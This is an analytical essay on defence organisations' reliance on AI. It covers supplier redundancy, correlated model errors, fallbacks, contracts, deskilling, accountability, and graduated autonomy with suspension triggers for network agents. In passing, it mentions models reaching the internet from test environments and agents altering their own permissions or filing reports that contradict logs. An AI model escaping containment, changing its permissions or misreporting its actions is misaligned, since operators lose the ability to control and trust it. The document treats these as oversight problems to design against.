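*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Having three suppliers on GenAI.mil should help prevent vendor lock, but it does much less to reduce the other forms of dependence.

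| Dependence | What could go wrong on GenAI.mil | Do three suppliers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A company leaves, or the government bans it | Yes, if users can move their work in time |
| Model | The model refuses a task or keeps making the same mistake | Partly, because the other models may do the same |
| Shared platform | The portal's login or network fails | No, because users reach all three through the portal |
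| Skills | Staff can't do a task without AI | No, and a ready replacement may hide the problem |

Having eight companies on the classified list also doesn't give the department eight independent AIs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computers that run other companies' models. NVIDIA makes chips that many AI developers use, and it has invested in Reflection. If two models ran in the same data centre, a power cut there would stop both, even if the department had separate contracts with their makers.

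An organisation can also depend on a model it never bought. Before the ban, defence contractors sold the US government products that contained Claude or were built with its help. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may now have to find and report where they use Anthropic's models, directly or indirectly. If a ministry asked each seller which AI models it used before signing a contract, the ministry would know whether its main system and its backup contained the same model.

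More suppliers also mean more connections. If three companies run their models on their own computers, the headquarters needs three approved routes out of its network, with an account and a set of keys for each. It can avoid these routes by running all three models itself, but then it has to buy the hardware and maintain three systems.

### When separate systems fail together

Common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. It can make a backup much less useful than it looks.

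Suppose the headquarters has two AI systems, and each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year. But suppose 30% of each system's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a fault in the network they share. Both are then down 30% × 1% = 0.3% of the time from shared failures. The remaining failures sometimes overlap by chance, which brings the total to about 0.305%, or nearly 27 hours a year.

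The second system is still worth having, since it cuts the time without AI from 88 hours to 27. But a planner who assumed the two systems fail independently would expect less than an hour.

If the shared causes stop all three systems, adding a third would save only about 26 minutes of downtime a year. Halving the shared causes, to 15% of failures, would save about 13 hours. The headquarters would therefore do much better to move its second system to another building than to add a third supplier.

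The 30% figure is invented, but failures at different suppliers can share a cause. In this year's incidents, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reached the internet from test environments that came from the same company, Irregular. A customer who had bought from both developers to spread the risk would probably not have known about this connection.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

An outage is easy to notice, so staff know when to switch to the backup, but a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. To guard against mistakes, the headquarters would have to send every request to both models and compare their answers.

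Using several models works only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

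*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It also found that models favoured similar models when grading answers. Approval by several agents, which the May guidance accepts for moderate-stakes actions, may therefore be a weak check even if the agents run on different companies' models.

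Neither study tested network changes, and both used models older than those on GenAI.mil today. The trend is also less alarming than it sounds, because better models make fewer mistakes overall and the questions they still get wrong tend to be hard for all of them. Two good models may have a larger share of their errors in common than two poor ones and still make fewer errors together.

The earlier figures show how much a comparison might catch. Suppose each model gets 100 out of 10,000 requests wrong, and 30% of those errors occur in both. Both models are then wrong on 30 requests, and only one is wrong on another 140. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the 30, the comparison misses 18 bad requests and flags the other 152 for a person to check. A single unchecked model would let 100 through, but 18 bad links could still do a lot of damage.

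The headquarters can't look up its own rate of joint errors, but it could measure it by giving both models past connection requests with known answers. It would need many requests, because at a rate of 30 joint errors in 10,000, a test with 300 requests would find about one.

A check that doesn't use AI may be more useful than another model. For example, a short program that rejects every firewall rule containing the word "any" shares no training data with a language model, and it will catch that mistake every time. However, it would miss a well-formed rule that names the wrong server, and an out-of-date list of servers would cause errors in both the program and the models.

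### What the backups cost

Every backup uses resources even when the AI is working. The figures below are for the invented headquarters. They are based on the assumptions that its fuel agent compiles reports from 40 depots every hour, that a clerk needs five minutes per depot to do the same, and that checking a disagreement between two models also takes five minutes.

| Backup | What it covers | What it costs |
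|---|---|---|
| A second supplier on standby | Loss of the main supplier | Another security review, more accounts and links, and tests of every procedure on both models |
| Two models on every request | Mistakes that only one of them makes | Twice the computing, and about 12.5 hours of checking per 10,000 requests |
| A copy of the model on the organisation's own computers | A supplier's departure; loss of the outside link | Hardware and people to run it, and a model that becomes outdated |
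| A conventional program | Failure of all the AI systems | Every change made and tested twice, and no help with cases nobody foresaw |
| Manual work | Failure of the automation as well | Four clerks on duty, or figures that one clerk updates every three hours and 20 minutes |
| A monthly four-hour drill for four clerks | Forgotten skills | 192 staff hours a year, and slower work during the drills |

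In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners advise that operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual work if an AI fails. For example, an AI at a waterworks might choose the best pressure for each hour, while an ordinary controller keeps the pump within safe limits. If the AI stops, the controller can hold a fixed setting that wastes some electricity but keeps the water running, and staff can adjust it by hand.

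Connection decisions also need a fallback, and the right one depends on the AI's job. If the agent that proposes links fails, the headquarters can leave the approved links as they are and wait to open new ones until a person has time to draft the request. This delays new connections. If the AI that isolates infected machines fails, doing nothing leaves the network open to an intruder, so a better fallback is a fixed rule that cuts off a machine when it shows one of a few well-known signs of attack. The rule will miss more attacks than the AI would, and staff have to keep its list of essential machines up to date even in years when the rule isn't used.

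Someone also has to decide when to switch to the fallback and when to switch back. A system that alternates between the AI and the fallback every few minutes could be worse than using either one alone. After an outage, the headquarters might keep the fallback running until an engineer has checked what the AI missed.

### What to put in the contract

A fallback is useless if the product won't run without its AI. Buyers can use the contract to secure the control over AI features that the December 2025 guidance recommends. A buyer could require the seller to show, before delivery, that the equipment still does its basic job with the AI off and the internet disconnected. The seller may charge for keeping the non-AI version working, and the buyer may pay for features it then turns off.

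Since 19 October 2026, a contract clause from the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, has covered many of its purchases of language-model systems. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it includes terms on notice of changes to the model, moving and deleting data, and planning for the end of the contract. These terms are weakest when a company sells someone else's model, because the seller remains responsible for these duties but may learn of a change no sooner than its customer.

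The clause doesn't apply to everything the defence department buys. The department has its own new contract language on "unbiased" AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers have 15 business days to respond when the department notifies them of an output that may break the rules. That is reasonable for an argument about wording but far too long if a model has started approving bad links, so the operator still needs its own way to turn the AI off. The terms also give the department grounds to act against a supplier that doesn't correct a violation, which could be another way to lose a model at short notice.

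Anthropic's case suggests a further contract term, the right to keep running an approved copy of a model for some months after the supplier leaves. This would help if a supplier went bankrupt or withdrew, but it wouldn't have helped the defence department, whose own leaders ordered the removal.

### Skills that staff no longer practise

Organisations can fall back on manual work only if people can still do it. The best-known measurement of this loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before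 and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The doctors were experienced, and the drop of six percentage points came within months. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the clinics, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have caused the drop. The 95% interval is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Still, the task resembles reading network logs, since both involve looking for something rare and easy to miss among a lot of normal material. An engineer who has relied on an AI to flag strange traffic may be worse at spotting it alone, possibly without knowing it.

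Recruits, by contrast, may never learn the skill. In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. A headquarters could therefore lose its manual fallback within a few years as its experienced clerks retire, even if those clerks keep their skills until they leave.

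Regular drills without AI are the obvious remedy. Nobody seems to have measured how often network staff need them, but if the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, one drill a year is probably too few. It might work better to let staff do a small share of their ordinary work by hand every week, though that work would take longer.

A drill should also test what people forget to plan for. If the duty officer turns the agent off without warning at three in the morning, the headquarters may discover that the only copy of the depots' telephone numbers is in the system the agent runs on. A drill announced a week ahead and held on a quiet afternoon could miss this problem, because all four clerks would be there with the numbers in front of them.

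## Who answers for these decisions, and how does an AI's authority change?

A drill can show whether staff can work without the AI, but somebody also has to answer for the decision to rely on it, by explaining it afterwards and accepting the consequences if it was careless. In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They let each organisation choose who is responsible, and warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

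### Who answers for one wrong link

Suppose the invented headquarters opens its fuel link, but the firewall rule names the wrong planning server. For three days, the hourly figures go to a machine that visiting contractors can read. The agent had taken the address from an out-of-date list, both authorising officials had signed the rule, and an engineer had entered it exactly as written.

The authorising officials answer for accepting the risk. They can fairly say that the address looked right, but they have to explain what check they relied on. The planning network's system owner, who runs it day to day, answers for the out-of-date list. The logistics system owner, who deployed the agent, answers for it. The security team answers for its review of the new link and for three days of unread logs.

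The commander answers for whether the link was needed. If the planners could have managed with a telephone call each morning, the headquarters took the risk for very little benefit. The commander also answers for any pressure on the officials to sign quickly. Within the limits of its contract, the supplier answers for whether the agent works as described and for any known faults it didn't disclose. It can't answer for whether the link was wise, because it doesn't know the networks.

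Investigators might stop at the agent, since its draft contained the error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes across the whole system. Here it would probably lead them to the list, because the agent, both officials and the engineer depended on it and nobody had the job of checking it.

### When a link joins two officials' systems

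An authorising official can accept risk only for their own system. The logistics official accepts the risk of fuel figures leaving their network, and the planning official accepts the risk of outside data entering theirs. The link therefore needs both signatures, and either official can block it.

Requiring both officials to sign still leaves some gaps. If the agent has an account on each network, each system owner may assume that the other is watching it. The agreement for the link could make the logistics owner answer for the agent wherever it acts, and let the planning owner suspend the agent's account on the planning network without anyone's approval. A later link from the planning network to an ally would also change the risk to logistics without the logistics official's signature. The agreement could require the planning official to give notice of any new link, so that the logistics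 official can reconsider the old one.

If the officials disagree, the link stays closed. A commander above both of them might have the power to overrule a refusal, but should then accept the risk in writing. Otherwise, the official who refused the risk would have to answer for it.

Officials also change jobs, and their successors inherit the links they approved. The headquarters could require each new official to sign for every inherited link within 60 days. This would take some time, but it would prevent a link from outlasting everyone who understood why it was there.

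### A decision table for the headquarters

The table below illustrates how the headquarters might divide the work and gives a reason for each entry. It isn't an official template.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who carries it out | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | The AI agent, because it knows which figures the planners lack | Both authorising officials, because each network takes on a new risk | A network engineer, so that the agent needs no access to the firewall | The security team, because it neither designed nor approved the link |
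| Widening it | A system owner, because the agent's task favours wide links | Both authorising officials, because the change may expose machines they never considered | A network engineer, who can compare the new rule with the old one | The security team, before anyone signs, because a one-word edit can expose hundreds of machines |
| Renewing it | The planning system owner, who knows whether the planners still use the feed | Both authorising officials, because the risks may have changed | A short conventional program, because only the expiry date changes | The security team, once a year, to find links that people renew out of habit |
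| Cutting it in an emergency | The AI agent or anyone who sees a problem, because delay helps an intruder | The system owners, in advance, because there is no time to ask | A short conventional program, because it is fast and predictable | The duty officer, at once, because a wrong cut could stop fuel deliveries |
| Restoring it | The planning system owner, who knows what the outage costs | Both authorising officials after an attack, because the risk has changed; both system owners after a false alarm, because it hasn't | A network engineer, who can test the link first | The security team, before the engineer reconnects it, because the intruder may still be there |

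The agent appears in just two of the 20 entries, and in both it can only propose. It can also tell a system owner that the planners have asked for ammunition stocks, but the owner must then argue for widening the link. Leaving this to a person does little harm, since the planners can wait a day for new data.

Renewal needs a default for when nobody acts. At the headquarters, an unsigned link closes on its expiry date, because automatic renewal would keep it open without anyone deciding to. Closing the feed in the middle of an operation could do as much harm as cutting it by mistake, so the program should warn both system owners a month before it expires and again a week before.

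The table leaves out planned cuts, which can follow the usual procedure of written notice.

### How an agent earns more authority

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more independence in small steps while people keep overseeing and understanding what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach, and recommend evaluating agents continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their scope. The US Army plans something similar for its agents, but neither the Army nor the agencies set a test for each step.

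The headquarters could extend authority in steps to an agent that recommends isolating suspicious logistics machines. At first, the duty officer makes every decision and the agent records its own answer separately, so that neither influences the other. If the answers match often enough, the agent can isolate machines itself during office hours, and later at night. Each step covers only one kind of action, because an agent that is good at isolating machines may still be bad at proposing links.

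If the agent's true error rate were 1%, it would get 299 decisions right in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. About 300 correct decisions in a row are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and resemble the ones the agent will face later. If 290 of the 300 were easy, the record shows mainly that the agent handles easy cases. Real attacks may be too rare to provide enough hard cases, so the security team would have to stage some and mix them with ordinary traffic in a way that the agent can't easily tell them apart.

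Besides a count of right answers, the record should include refused requests and a comparison of the agent's reports with the firewall's log, as should the figures that Army Cyber Command could publish about its agents. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems for this kind of cross-check.

The two authorising officials should use evidence from the security team to decide whether the agent moves up a step that affects both networks. For a step that affects only the logistics network, that network's official can decide alone. The agent's developers and the staff who want faster service can argue for the change, but they shouldn't decide, because they benefit from it without accepting the risk. If each grant expires after six months, the officials have to review the record before they extend it.

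### What should trigger withdrawal

Taking authority away should be easier than granting it. At the headquarters, the duty officer can suspend the agent immediately without anyone else's approval, but the officials who granted its authority have to approve before it can resume work.

Some events should lead to suspension the first time they happen, such as an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions, an action against a machine on the essential list, or a report that contradicts the firewall's log. The log might be wrong, but staff can check this while the agent is suspended.

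Ordinary mistakes need a different rule, because even a good agent makes some. Suppose 1% of the agent's isolations are normally wrong, and the headquarters suspends it after three wrong ones in a batch of 100. The headquarters would then suspend a normal agent in about 8% of batches, and an agent whose error rate had risen to 5% in about 88%. A limit of two would catch the higher error rate more often, but it would also suspend a normal agent in about a quarter of batches, and staff might start to ignore the rule.

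The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest scoring how far to trust each agent and lowering the score when the agent behaves abnormally. The score would also need an upper limit, because an attacker who stole an agent's keys would inherit whatever authority the agent had earned through good behaviour.

A suspended agent should return to an earlier step instead of immediately regaining its old authority. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions so staff can go back to one whose behaviour they know.

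### Why a model update should reopen the question

A record of 300 correct decisions is evidence only about the model that made them. At two decisions a day, a replacement would need five months to build a record of the same length. If its first 30 decisions were all correct, the headquarters could rule out only error rates above roughly 10%.

Military lawyers are debating a similar question about weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. An opinion article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, asks whether AI that supports targeting decisions needs another review after its model is updated, retrained or replaced. It proposes that Defence publish a trigger for such reviews. Article 36 wouldn't apply to a fuel link, which isn't a weapon, but the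 reason for checking again after a change is the same.

After each update, the headquarters can test the new model in an afternoon on saved past cases with known answers, rather than wait another five months. It runs each case several times, because an agent may answer the same question differently. The old model keeps its authority in the meantime, if the headquarters can still run it. The new one stays a step lower, working alongside the duty officer, until the officials have seen how it handles live traffic as well as the saved cases.

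New tools, instructions or permissions can also change an agent's behaviour, even if its model stays the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions shouldn't require a full review, but the security team, rather than the supplier, should decide whether a change is that minor.

### How official texts handle an AI's authority

The May guidance has the most detail on changing an agent's authority. Australia's agentic AI addendum, announced by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) on 4 June, puts more weight on supervision. It supplements the technical standard that government agencies use for AI, and covers agents from design to safe shutdown. Authorised staff should be able to watch an agent in real time, intervene, and pause or stop it. The level of control should depend on how the agent is used.

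DTA's "continuous supervision" is hard to apply to an action that takes a second. If the headquarters' program cuts a link at 3 a.m., the duty officer can stop the next cut but not that one. Supervision of fast actions therefore depends heavily on the conditions people set beforehand.

The Australian defence department's AI policy of March 2026 is more general. According to The Cove, it requires AI use to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. A commander could apply "proportionate controls" to a network agent by requiring a longer record before it may cut an essential link. But The Cove argues that the policy doesn't yet define an operational standard, at least for targeting, so two commanders could require very different records and both claim to comply.

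JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider doctrine, as quoted by The Cove, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording sensibly allows people to be closely involved in opening a link and less involved in isolating an office computer. But someone has to write down what is appropriate for each action, because otherwise an agent's operators could call almost any arrangement appropriate after the fact.

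All four texts keep people responsible, and all would probably allow the headquarters' program to isolate an ordinary machine under conditions people had set.

### The Pentagon's renamed AI office

The US defence department announced on 13 November 2026 that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Soldier Systems (2026) reproduces the official release. The new name follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's text, included in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to the same technologies and doesn't require changes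 to existing regulations or contracts.

The release announces no change in the office's responsibilities. The office's programmes and partnerships continue, and its job is still to get AI tools to the armed forces "at speed and scale". The release mentions no role in approving network connections.

A more substantial change came on 14 August 2025, when the deputy secretary of defense made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, as CDAO (2025) announced. The deputy secretary's memo presented the move as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). A defence official said the office would keep its legal responsibilities and the move would add no layers of review, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. An office tasked with spreading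 AI quickly is badly placed to judge whether an agent has earned more authority, so that decision should stay with the officials who accept the risk.

It has also become harder to find out who holds which job. The office's old website named at least nine officials, including the director of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the new site names two, and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs Maven. An anonymous source told her that Maven's previous director had left and that several other senior jobs were vacant. A military unit whose systems exchange data with Maven needs to know whom to call when something goes wrong, though the department may know who is in charge and there can be security reasons not to publish every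 name.

### Can one person answer for thousands of decisions?

Suppose a larger headquarters lets its systems isolate machines 1,000 times a month under one official's signature. Reviewing each decision for five minutes would take 83 hours a month, about half the official's working time. The official would have other work, so most of the decisions would go unread.

A critic could say the official is then responsible only on paper. The Cove describes an even harder case, in which a commander has 90 seconds to act on an AI's target recommendation and must answer for a system they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". Blaming someone who had no real chance to prevent a mistake is unfair and doesn't prevent the next one. It may even make the developer, the system owner and the security team less careful, because they can all point to the official's signature.

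People in charge already answer for work they don't see. The Cove cites command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. Under Article 86, a superior can be responsible for a subordinate's breach of the laws of war if the superior had information that should have revealed it and didn't take feasible steps to prevent it. Isolating a computer is very different, but a similar test would be fair to the official. They would answer for the conditions they signed, for checking whether the system kept to them, and for how they responded to signs of trouble.

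Staff can check a random 60 of the 1,000 decisions in five hours a month. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but if only 0.5% are wrong, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling therefore works for common mistakes, but rare ones call for firm limits on what any single decision can do, such as the list of machines that the system may never isolate.

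I think this reply works for isolating ordinary machines, where each mistake is small and staff can reverse it. It doesn't work for opening links, because a single mistake in 1,000 decisions could leak data that nobody can recover, and a sample probably wouldn't include it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that owners should use only components they fully understand and whose risks they accept. Nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches its answers, so on a strict reading no owner could use one. An official can still understand what the agent can reach, what it may do there and how to stop it. An official who can't explain those things without the supplier's help isn't ready to sign off on the agent's use.

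The official also needs the time and power to do the job. Carroll found that an authorising official may have hundreds of systems and only a handful of staff. If each of 200 systems needed five hours of sampling a month, the work would take 1,000 hours a month, which is more than six full-time staff could do. An organisation that won't pay for those staff should let its systems make fewer decisions without human approval.
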